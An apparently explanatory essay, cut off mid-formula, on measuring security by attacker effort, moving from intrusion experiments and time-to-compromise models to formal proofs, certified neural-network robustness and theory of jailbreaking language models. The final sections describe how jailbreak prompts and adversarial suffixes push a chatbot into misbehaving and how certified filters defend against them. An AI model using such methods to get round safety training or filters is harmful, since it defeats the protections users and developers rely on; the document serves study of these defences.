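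Owners usually want to know how many years a system is likely to go without a breach. To estimate that from attacker effort, they need a second model of how much effort attackers will spend each year, which Littlewood and colleagues deliberately left out. Reliability engineers make the same separation when they judge a reactor's shutdown system by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), because the number of emergencies in a year doesn't show how well the system handles each one.

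### Falling and rising hazards

A constant hazard is plausible for random demands but not for a person with a plan. Attackers try their most promising ideas first. Suppose that each idea takes a day to try, that the best one has a 20% chance of working, and that every later idea is half as promising as the one before. The hazard falls from 20% on the first day to 10% on the second and 5% on the third. The probability that all the ideas fail is

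0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65

So R(e) never drops below 0.65, even with unlimited effort. The mean effort to breach is infinite, yet one attacker in five gets in on the first day, so an owner who quoted only the mean would badly mislead a customer. Littlewood and colleagues think attackers could reasonably hold such beliefs, since they cannot be sure that the system has a weakness they can use. An exponential distribution cannot represent these beliefs, because its constant hazard makes a breach certain eventually.

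Learning from failed attempts raises an attacker's chance of success on the next one. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tries n possible passwords in random order without repeating any. After m failures, the next try succeeds with probability 1/(n − m). With 1,000 passwords, that chance is one in 1,000 at the start, one in 500 halfway through and one in two when two are left. An attacker who has ruled out 900 passwords could also sell the list, and the buyer would then need far less effort.

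These tendencies might roughly cancel and leave a hazard close to constant. An owner may also see a roughly constant hazard if many attackers come one after another and most give up early, because the owner then faces a long series of similar short attacks, even though each attacker's own chances fall. Under the simplest version of this model, R depends only on the total effort, so 1,000 people who each spend an hour are exactly as dangerous as one person who spends 1,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that this was reasonable. In the password example, 1,000 people who do not share their guesses will repeat one another's, which a single attacker would avoid.

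The largest concession Littlewood and colleagues made was that security never has the "fixed operational profile" that reliability engineers assume, because attackers abandon a line of attack when it stops looking promising and invent attacks that neither they nor the owner had imagined at the start. They did not think this ruled out probability. To the owner, a newly invented attack looks much like a natural event that the designers failed to foresee, and engineers already deal with those. But the comparison is too generous, because attackers use a new attack more often once it has caused a failure, and a reactor's surroundings do not respond to failures in that way.

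### Two people with different probabilities

A system's owner might know all its weaknesses but not which attacks will come, while the attacker chooses the attacks without knowing which will work. Littlewood and colleagues therefore gave the owner and the attacker separate security functions, and saw no reason for the two functions to agree. They treated probability as a measure of what a person believes given the available evidence, so both functions can be reasonable even if they differ.

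Some breaches never appear in the owner's records, because a competent spy leaves no trace. Littlewood and colleagues suggested a partial correction. After a security test, the testers can tell the owner about every breach they achieved. An owner who noticed only half of them should assume that the record of real attacks also omits breaches. This works only if real attackers are about as easy to notice as the testers were.

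They also advised starting with systems that need only modest security, because attackers breach those often enough to provide data. As with ordinary reliability testing, the method is therefore hardest to check for the systems whose owners most want a figure.

### Student attackers and malware alarms

Answering most of these questions requires data, and *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, 1994) described a pilot experiment to find out whether anyone could collect it. Two members of that team, Jonsson and Olovsson, continued the work in Sweden. For *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997), they had twelve pairs of undergraduates attack a network of Unix computers while recording what they did. The students achieved 59 breaches.

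Jonsson and Olovsson divided the attacks into three phases. In the learning phase, the students knew too little to get far, and the companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any breach at this stage to luck. In the standard attack phase, they tried known methods and succeeded much more often. When those methods ran out, they entered the innovative phase, where they had to invent their own attacks and successes became rare again. The times between breaches in the standard phase appeared to follow an exponential distribution, so Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that the methods engineers use for failing components might apply.

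The phases fit the earlier reasoning well, since the hazard rises with learning, stays level while the known attacks last and then falls. But Jonsson and Olovsson worked out the phases from this and similar experiments, so the data are not an independent test of their hypothesis. Fifty-nine breaches are also too few to distinguish an exponential distribution from others of a similar shape. And a constant hazard is most plausible for attackers like these students, who were working through known attacks, whereas a determined professional might spend most of a campaign in the other two phases, where the exponential distribution does not apply.

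*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2013) used far more data, covering 203,025 intrusions on 261,757 computers over almost three years. The exponential distribution fitted worse than the alternatives. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, fitted the time between intrusions better, and a Pareto distribution, which follows a power law, fitted the time to the first intrusion better. Later intrusions on the same computer came faster than earlier ones.

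Holm's result does not show that the hazard changes on any one computer. Differences between computers can produce a power law in the average, just as differences between requests did for repeated jailbreak attempts. If each computer has a constant hazard λ, and λ varies between computers according to a gamma distribution, with density proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ), then the share of computers that are still clean at time t is

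share still clean = (β/(β + t))^α

This is a form of the Pareto distribution. The same differences may also explain some of the speeding up, because only frequently infected machines contribute a fifth or sixth interval.

Holm's intrusions were also alarms from malware detectors, and he measured the gaps between them in calendar time. Most malware spreads without anyone choosing the victim, so the gaps depend on how much malware is circulating and on what users click. The data omit every intrusion that set off no alarm. The study is good evidence against assuming exponential times when planning for everyday infections, but it provides little evidence about how much effort a targeted attack takes, which is what Littlewood and colleagues wanted to know.

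### Building a time to compromise from its parts

Engineers who need an estimate of attacker effort for a particular system cannot wait for breaches. In *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) calculated one for a small industrial control system from a count of its known weaknesses. Their measure, time to compromise, expresses effort in days and assumes that the attacker works at a steady rate.

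Let v be the number of known vulnerabilities on a computer that would give an attacker full control of it. The attacker already has m exploits, which are programs or methods for using one particular vulnerability, and a public database lists k = 9,447 vulnerabilities in all. If the exploits fall evenly across the list, about vm/k of them should fit this computer, and the chance that at least one fits is

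P₁ = 1 − e^(−vm/k)

McQueen and colleagues assumed that a novice has 50 exploits, because the public website Metasploit offered that many in an easy-to-use form. They guessed that an expert has 450. They also assumed that an attacker with an exploit that fits needs one working day on average. They chose one day "somewhat arbitrarily", based partly on the Swedish experiment, in which a pair of students needed about four hours per breach.

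If no exploit fits, the attacker picks a known vulnerability and tries to find or write an exploit for it. Each try takes 5.8 days, which was then the average time between the announcement of a vulnerability and the appearance of code that used it. An expert succeeds on the first try. A novice can use only 15% of vulnerabilities, so a novice needs several tries and may run out of vulnerabilities to try. One member of the team arrived at the 15% by looking at 20 vulnerabilities and judging three of them easy enough for a novice.

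An attacker who runs out, or who faces a computer with no known vulnerabilities, has to wait for a new one. McQueen and colleagues assumed that one turns up every 30.42 days on average. If s is the share of vulnerabilities that the attacker can use, the wait plus the time to get an exploit is

t₃ = (1/s − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8

The expected time to compromise is the average of the three cases, weighted by their probabilities. Write t₂ for the average time in the second case and u = (1 − s)^v for the chance that none of the known vulnerabilities is usable:

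T = P₁ × 1 day + (1 − P₁)(1 − u) × t₂ + (1 − P₁)u × t₃

For an expert, s is 1, so u is zero whenever a computer has at least one known vulnerability. The weakest computer in the control system had 19 known vulnerabilities, so vm/k is 0.905, P₁ is about 0.6, and T is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or 2.9 days. After engineers improved the system, that computer had 11 left.

| Attacker | 19 known vulnerabilities | 11 known | None known |
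|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 days | 79.1 days | 193.4 days |
| Beginner | 13.2 days | 15.2 days | 92.0 days |
| Intermediate | 6.5 days | 7.6 days | 45.9 days |
| Expert | 2.9 days | 3.8 days | 21.0 days |

Scanning software found 86% fewer serious vulnerabilities across the whole system after the improvements, but the estimated time an expert would need to break in rose by less than a day. McQueen and colleagues put the increase at 13% to 30% depending on skill, though their own figures for a novice differ by 43%. The model's most useful result is that the last few repairs matter most. With one known vulnerability left, an expert would need 5.6 days by the formula, so repairing the first 18 adds 2.7 days and repairing the last one adds more than 15.

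The number of days is much less trustworthy than the pattern. McQueen and colleagues said that they had not validated the estimates, and that exploits are not spread evenly across vulnerabilities, since attackers prefer exploits that work on many machines. They also miscalculated the waiting time. They assumed that discoveries come at a constant rate, which makes the process memoryless, so the average wait is the full 30.42 days from any starting point. But they subtracted half of that, reasoning that an attacker arrives, on average, midway between two discoveries. Correcting this raises the expert's time from 21.0 days to 36.2.

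The result also depends on tools that the owner does not control. If experts learned to write an exploit in one day instead of 5.8, the improved computer's time to compromise would drop from 3.8 days to one, with no change to the computer. Yet the model is easy to use, and Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski (2018) count it among the most successful measures in the field, though they try to correct its mathematical and methodological shortcomings in *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*.

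### Letting a market set the figure

Stuart Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002) suggested measuring security with a price instead of a model. If an attacker's cheapest way into a program is to obtain an unrepaired vulnerability, the price of that vulnerability roughly measures the program's strength. The program's maker can find this price by offering a reward and raising it until somebody claims it. If $50,000 attracts nobody and $60,000 attracts a seller, the market price lies between the two.

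The price of a vulnerability combines time, skill and equipment in one unit, so no one has to decide how many hours of a novice's work equal one hour of an expert's. It also falls when new tools make vulnerabilities cheaper to find, because sellers will accept less. AI developers publish a related figure when they report how many hours or dollars testers needed to find a jailbreak.

An unclaimed reward shows that the price of a vulnerability is higher than the reward only if capable people knew about the offer, believed that the maker would pay and had no better buyer. The price also depends on demand, so a vulnerability in an obscure program may sell for very little even if it was hard to find. And buyers can reuse a vulnerability. If one costs $100,000 and works on 10,000 computers, the attacker pays $10 for each, so an owner who compares the full price with the value of one computer will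 greatly overestimate how safe it is. The price also doesn't account for attackers who bribe an employee instead.

### Why cryptographers can count in bits

Cryptography is the one part of security where people routinely state the attacker's effort as a number. A cipher has a strength of n bits if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps. If guessing is the best way to find a 128-bit key, an attacker needs 2¹²⁷ guesses on average, which would take about five billion billion years at a trillion guesses a second. Adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work and barely increases the user's.

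Several of the difficulties that Littlewood and colleagues listed do not arise with a cipher. The program draws the key uniformly at random, so no guess is more likely to succeed than another and the hazard does not start high. Each failed guess rules out one key and gives the attacker no other information, so the hazard rises only negligibly over any feasible attack. The cipher's specification is also short and public, so mathematicians can count an attack's steps on paper without having to find someone to carry it out.

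A password of six lower-case letters chosen at random has about 28 bits of entropy. When people choose their own passwords, attackers try names and common words first, so they find many passwords almost at once and a few only after a long time. The hazard, which is the chance that the next guess succeeds if all earlier ones have failed, therefore falls as guessing continues, and no single number of bits describes the effort.

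Even in cryptography, the figure for attacker effort refers to the best attack found so far. A 2,048-bit key for RSA, a widely used system, provides only about 112 bits of security, because factoring a large number is much faster than trying every key. A new attack can also suddenly make a system easy to break. SIKE was an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and its smallest version was supposed to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit cipher. Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, broke that version in about an hour on a single processor core.

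Cryptographers often prove that breaking a scheme would be at least as hard as solving some well-known mathematical problem, but they disagree about how much such proofs are worth. Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, argued that the proofs are often of limited relevance and lead to confusing papers. Goldreich, in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), called that view "utterly wrong". Either way, the proofs and security levels in bits describe only the mathematics, so they do not cover a program that leaks the key or a person who gives it away.

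### How little anyone had checked

For other kinds of security, the sceptics' first complaint is a lack of evidence. *Quantified security is a weak hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed work on measuring security from 1981 to 2008 and sorted it by what it measured, what it assumed and how it had been tested. Verendel found that the validity of most methods was "strikingly unclear". Researchers had borrowed assumptions from reliability theory and economics without good evidence that these held for systems under attack, and they rarely compared their methods with data or with one another. Verendel cites Littlewood and colleagues, the Swedish experiment, McQueen and colleagues' model and Schechter's proposal.

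Verendel called the hypothesis weak rather than false. He worried that people might rely on numbers that nobody had checked. The time-to-compromise model is a good example, because it gives its answers to a tenth of a day and has an error in one term that nearly halves the expert's result for a fully repaired computer. Holm's study, published four years later, did the kind of checking that Verendel had asked for. It tested an assumption that security researchers had borrowed from reliability theory, and the assumption did badly.

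A post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, objected that Verendel had used the wrong standard by asking whether numbers can correctly represent security. The post argued that numbers can't correctly represent health either, but many aspects of health are worth measuring, and a measure can be useful without being correct. This is a fair point about the word "security", and it favours narrow figures such as the time a certain kind of attacker takes to get past a certain defence. But it does not answer the complaint about evidence. Doctors trust blood pressure because they have followed large numbers of patients and seen who fell ill, and hardly anyone had done the equivalent for security measures.

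### Claims that no observation can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that part of the problem would remain no matter how much data people collected. A breach proves that a system was insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, because the breach may not have happened yet. So nobody can ever refute the claim that a system is insecure.

Security advice relies heavily on claims of this kind. One example is the rule that a password must have more than six characters to be secure. Refuting it would require a secure password of six or fewer characters, but no amount of use can show that a password is secure. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, and a defender of the rule can reply that he has been lucky so far. By contrast, a single successful attack refutes the claim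 that a measure is enough to keep attackers out.

New attacks therefore add measures to the list, and nothing ever removes one. Herley's example is the advice to use a different random password for every account. A user with 100 accounts and 40-bit passwords has to remember 4,000 bits for the passwords and another 525 for which password belongs to which account. The total of 4,525 bits is equivalent to memorising the first 1,362 digits of π. Each rule came from a real attack, but nobody can follow them all, and users have no way to tell which to drop.

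Weaker claims have the same problem. Suppose someone says only that a measure improves security, and a study finds that people who use it suffer as many breaches as people who don't. Supporters can say that the measure is a second line of defence that has not yet been needed, that attackers switched to an easier route, or that the attack is too rare for the study to detect. If the attack hits one user in a million each year, even a study of several million people would need years to find a difference. Each excuse may be true, but if someone would accept all of them, no result could count against their claim.

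Measuring security by attacker effort can also avoid the question of whether users who follow security advice lose less money. If "secure" means "takes many guesses", then a longer random password is more secure by definition, and testers can confirm it with a password-cracking program. Answering the question about losses requires knowing how often attackers guess passwords and how often they steal them by methods that work equally well at any length.

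Herley's solution is to state the conditions and the period in advance. "Attackers of this kind will get in within a year" can be refuted, unlike "this system is insecure". The security function can express such a claim. If a supplier claims R(100 hours) = 0.95 for professional testers who have the source code, a customer could hire ten such teams for 100 hours each. If the claim is true, three or more of them will get in only about 1% of the time, so three successes would be strong evidence against it. A condition such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker" would make the test useless, because the supplier could always say afterwards that the attackers were more motivated than that. Certification schemes that score an attack by the expertise, time and equipment it needs are one attempt to specify the conditions.

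Herley still sees a use for probability. He argues that people who refuse to estimate the chance of an attack must still decide which defences to pay for, so they end up judging which threats sound plausible, which is also subjective and harder for anyone else to check. He adds that real attackers have limited knowledge and that switching methods takes effort, which makes probabilities "very useful in practice". This supports using effort figures for the many criminals who look for easy targets, since doubling the effort an attack takes will send some of them elsewhere. It gives less support for using them for a system that one well-funded opponent is determined to enter.

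However carefully the measure is worded, testing cannot establish the least effort such an opponent would need. A tester who gets in after ten hours has put an upper limit on the effort a breach requires, but one who gives up after 1,000 hours has not put a lower limit on it, because the next person may have a better idea. The same is true of ciphers, as the breaking of SIKE showed. But the best-known ciphers have stayed the same for decades while experts tried to break them, whereas most software changes every few weeks, and each new version may contain a weakness that nobody has looked for yet.

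## The view that only a bound over all inputs will do

Testing cannot establish how little effort the best attacker would need, but a proof can sometimes show that no amount of effort is enough. Engineers who want this kind of assurance choose a set S of inputs that an attacker could send and try to prove a statement of this form:

for every input x in S, the system behaves acceptably on x

The statement does not include an operational profile. If it is true, the failure region contains no inputs from S, so the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is zero for every distribution over S. This holds even if an attacker picks the distribution after reading the source code, however many attempts they make and whatever they learn from each one. Herley's point that no observation can show a system to be secure still holds, because the statement would be established by proof rather than observation.

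A worst-case bound can be greater than zero. For example, keyed hashing limits the average number of collisions for every set of keys that an attacker picks without knowing the secret.

### Proving that a program cannot crash

Suppose a program rejects any name longer than 256 characters, then copies the name into a space that holds 256. A proof that it never writes outside the space can let n be the length of any name. After the check, n is at most 256. The program writes to positions 0 to n − 1, so the last position is at most 255, which is inside the space. These few steps cover every possible name. Proofs about real programs need far more steps, mostly because of loops. For each loop, the prover has to find a statement that is true at the start and that each pass keeps true. A small program called a proof checker can confirm every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

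Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude, in a collaboration with Theorem, had written them for 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by fuzzing, or running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude proved that the test programs would pass on every input, not just those the fuzzer had tried. According to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs.

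The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines. During this work, Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

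The property is narrow. A decompression library that always returned an empty file could satisfy it, as long as it never crashed. The guarantee also covers only 239 entry points, so an attacker who can reach another part of a library is outside S. Richer properties are possible, though. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard. In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved several security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026). One is forward secrecy, which means that somebody who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.

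### What a proof takes for granted

Every such proof is about a model of a computer and doesn't cover hardware that departs from that model. A spreadsheet proved correct in 1994 on the assumption that processors divide correctly would still have given wrong answers on a Pentium. Claude's proofs assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified Linux. Few servers use RISC-V chips, but Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, has since presented a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, which is much more common.

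The software around a verified program can fail too. The kirancodes.me post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib verified in Lean, a language for writing and checking proofs. The fuzzing found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

People also have to write down what they want proved. The Signal proofs are 6.5 million lines long and rest on about 26,000 unproved lines that describe the processor and the desired properties. Lean checks the proofs, so reviewers can ignore them, but a mistake in the 26,000 lines could make the result worthless. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, say that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that AI writes the proofs.

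A specification also limits what kind of attacker the proof covers. A correct proof that a program never prints a secret number would not cover how long the program takes to reply, so an attacker who timed its replies might still work out the number, as in the earlier search for a 32-bit constant.

### The probability that a program is perfect

An assessor who accepts every step of a proof can still doubt that the program will never fail, because the model or the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, express this doubt as a number. They call a program perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however much anyone uses it. They avoid the word "correct" because a program can meet detailed requirements that are mistaken.

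Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to believe that it is free of faults, so it had to show a pfd of at most 0.001. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that its designers might plausibly have claimed that it had no design faults at all. Let p_A be the main system's pfd and p_B the probability that the backup is not perfect. Then

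probability that both fail on a random demand ≤ p_A × p_B

The backup can fail only if it is imperfect. If we cautiously assume that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does, both fail exactly when the main system fails and the backup is imperfect. Whether the backup is imperfect was settled when its designers finished it, so it doesn't depend on which demand comes next, and the probabilities of these two events can be multiplied. If the main system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is p_A = 0.001 and the probability that the backup is imperfect is p_B = 0.01, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most one in 100,000. Multiplying the two systems' pfds would not be valid, because demands that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other.

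Littlewood and Rushby considered only random demands, but their formula is also informative about attacks. An attacker who knows a demand that defeats the main system raises p_A to one, so the bound rises from one in 100,000 to p_B, or 1%. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is still at most 1% however many attempts they make, because every attempt will fail if the backup is perfect. If each attempt instead had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%.

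Finding a value for p_B is difficult because nobody can run a program many times and count how often it is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining the program as a random draw from all the programs that a similar team might have produced for the same problem, but nobody can sample that population either. In practice, assessors would judge p_B from the proof, their confidence in the specification and a record of tests without failures. They would also have to consider how their doubts about the two systems are related, since a misunderstanding of the reactor could affect both.

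A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, relaxed the requirement by allowing the backup to be "quasi-perfect", with a pfd so small that a whole fleet of such systems would probably never see a failure. That is as good as perfection for a reactor, but not against an attacker, who needs only one failing input.

### Bounds for a neural network

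Proofs became attractive for neural networks too, because defences that researchers had tested but not proved kept failing against better attacks. The property to be proved is usually local robustness, which means that no change to one particular input, up to a stated size, alters the network's answer.

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. Each hidden neuron uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

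h₁ = ReLU(x + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

The network outputs "yes" when y is above zero. At x = 0, y is 1.5, so the output is "yes". The task is to prove that the output is "yes" for every x between −1 and 1.

The quickest method passes ranges through the network. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does h₁, while h₂ lies between 0 and 1. These ranges give a lowest possible y of 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which proves nothing. But h₁ is 0 only when x = −1, and h₂ is 1 only when x = 1, so no input produces both.

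Linear bound propagation avoids this mistake by writing each neuron's limits in terms of x. Over this range h₁ is exactly x + 1, and h₂ never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. So

y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (x + 1)/2 + 0.5

This is at least 0.5 when x is at least −1, and the proof is complete.

When straight-line bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. Here, plain ranges are enough after one split at x = 0. For negative x, h₂ is 0 and y is at least 0.5. For positive x, h₁ is at least 1 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is again at least 0.5. But every neuron whose input could be positive or negative may need its own split. Fifty such neurons could produce 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion.

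### What verifiers can prove

Eleven teams entered the 2026 neural network verification competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, and adjusts the slopes of the bounds to make them as tight as possible.

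One benchmark in the competition used image classifiers trained to be easier to certify. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a change of 2/255 moves each value by at most two steps. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the classification. The tool had 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images | Largest change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
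|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At 8/255, a change people would hardly notice in most photographs, the better network is certified robust on barely a third of the images. It also misclassifies 43% of unaltered images, a large sacrifice of accuracy for robustness. The wide network at 2/255 may be more robust than its certified accuracy suggests, because the tool timed out on one image in seven.

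Certified accuracy is partly an average-case figure. Each certificate covers every small change to one image, but the 66% is a share of a test set chosen as a sample of ordinary use. An attacker who can choose the starting image will choose one from the other 34%.

Some smaller problems avoid this weakness. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have only five inputs and 300 neurons, so the competition's properties for them can cover whole ranges of flight conditions. Another set of tasks covers every state of a control system, but those systems have two to six dimensions.

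The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of its properties allowed only a single pixel to change. The competition also included vision transformers, which share their basic design with chatbots. Their makers had cut them down to two or three layers and allowed input changes of 1/255.

The verifiers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues gave a tool 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. Several benchmarks exist only to catch false proofs, including one with counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. Many verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so a proof that holds in exact arithmetic can fail on the machine for inputs very close to the boundary between two answers.

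### Certifying by adding noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks that are too large for bound propagation, because it doesn't look inside them. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the answer that the network gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ for each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the network gives its top answer on a share p of noisy copies, that answer stays the same unless an attacker moves the image by at least

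R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a share p of the bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. The distance an image has moved is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its colour values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

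The formula comes from the network that is easiest to fool for a given p, the share of noisy copies of the image that get the top answer. In this network, a flat boundary separates the top answer from the rest, and it must lie Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations of the noise from the image, which is the distance R. As long as the attacker moves the image by less than R, more than half of the noisy copies still get the top answer.

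If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. An attacker could change one colour value completely, a distance of 1, without changing the answer. But a typical photograph has 150,528 colour values after resizing for a classifier, and a distance of 1.16 spread evenly over them changes each by only 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps in a colour value's range.

The defender has to estimate p by sampling. This is random testing again, but an attacker cannot spoil it, because the defender draws the noise. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Doubling that radius by sampling alone would take more than 500 trillion copies. Stronger noise would take less computation, but it makes the image harder to recognise. The remaining 0.1% applies to each image separately, so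 an attacker who submits 1,000 images could expect up to one false certificate.

### Why a chatbot is harder

A similar proof for a chatbot would be difficult mainly because "harmful answer" lacks a precise definition, while a crash has one. The same answer about a medicine's lethal dose is useful to a nurse and dangerous if given to a poisoner. There is also no obvious counterpart to a small change in a colour value, because adding the word "not" to a request can reverse its meaning. The number of possible prompts is a lesser obstacle, since Claude's proofs covered files far longer than any prompt.

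The safeNLP benchmark in the 2026 competition shows how far verifiers have got with language. It contains two small text classifiers, each with 128 hidden neurons, one of which recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers collected reworded versions of a sentence and drew the smallest box around their numbers, and the verifier has to show that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The guarantee does not cover the model that produces the numbers, and an attacker can try wordings that fall outside the box.

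### The argument that any behaviour can be prompted

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that for a chatbot, the statement about every input isn't just hard to prove but false. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ writes badly behaved text and P₊ writes well-behaved text. Safety training makes α very small, so the model rarely misbehaves unprompted. But a prompt acts as evidence about which source is writing. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s,

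odds that the bad source is writing = [α/(1 − α)] × [P₋(s)/P₊(s)]

If the prompt consists of sentences that the bad source would typically write, each one multiplies the second bracket by a factor of roughly e^β or more, where β measures how different the two sources are. After n sentences the odds are about αe^(βn), which grows exponentially and overtakes any α above zero. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1, and prove that some prompt brings the model's average score to within ε of the worst score guaranteed for the bad source, or below it. The number of sentences this takes is

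(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Suppose α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.01. The logarithms are 20.7, 4.6 and 1.4, so the length is 26.7/5, or about 5.3 sentences. If better training makes α 1,000 times smaller, the attacker needs only 1.4 more sentences. A developer who sampled the model at random would measure a thousandfold improvement in the average case, even though the worst case had hardly changed.

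Wolf and colleagues extend the result to simple defences. Generating 1,000 answers and releasing the best-behaved one adds ln(1,000)/β to the required prompt length, which is 1.4 sentences here. Fixed instructions at the start of a conversation lengthen the required prompt in proportion to their own length. The model's refusals during the conversation count as evidence for the good source, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

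The abstract states the result for any behaviour with "a finite probability of being exhibited by the model", which is broader than what the theorem proves. For example, if a model writes a harmful sentence one time in a million, whatever came before, the behaviour has a probability above zero, but no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because a source that always wrote harmful sentences could have no share in its output. The model writes n harmful sentences in a row with probability 10^(−6n), so the source's share α could not exceed 10^(−6n) for any n and must be zero.

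The theorem therefore requires a bad source that has a positive share of the mixture and stays bad after every possible prompt. Each further sentence must also keep helping to distinguish the two sources. Whether real models meet these conditions is an empirical question, but the success of jailbreaks that fill a prompt with examples of a model complying suggests that many do, at least roughly.

Wolf and colleagues ran a test on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. Nobody knows how to extract a bad source from a model, so they trained a copy to make disagreeable statements as a stand-in. The original chat model tended to become disagreeable too after about three sentences from the copy, which was close to the length that their fitted values of α and β predicted. Fixed instructions delayed the change by about one sentence. The estimated β was five times larger than for the same model before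 safety training, so they suspect that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

The experiment supports the mechanism, but disagreeableness is a tone that a model can pick up from a few examples. The experiment does not show that the same method would extract working instructions for a weapon, and the method could not do so if the model had never learned them. It also does not test whether the bad source stays bad after every prompt. The theorem applies to a model on its own, but a developer can put a separate program between the model and the user.

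### Certificates for language models

One such program is a filter that checks prompts, and Kumar and colleagues proposed a certified version in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). Many jailbreaks add a string of apparent nonsense to the end of a harmful request. The method deletes the last word piece, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d, and runs the filter on the original prompt and every shortened one. If the nonsense has at most d pieces, one of the shortened prompts is the plain request. So if the filter catches the plain request, the method also catches the request with any such ending. An attacker can still reword the request. The share of plain requests that the filter catches is also another average over a test set.

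Emde and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, bound the probability of an answer for every possible prompt. Their method is for chatbots with a narrow job, such as customer service. They train a small second model, G, on the permitted topic only, and it scores an answer y without seeing the prompt. The main model L drafts an answer to prompt x, and the system releases it only if

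L(y given x) ≤ c^N × G(y)

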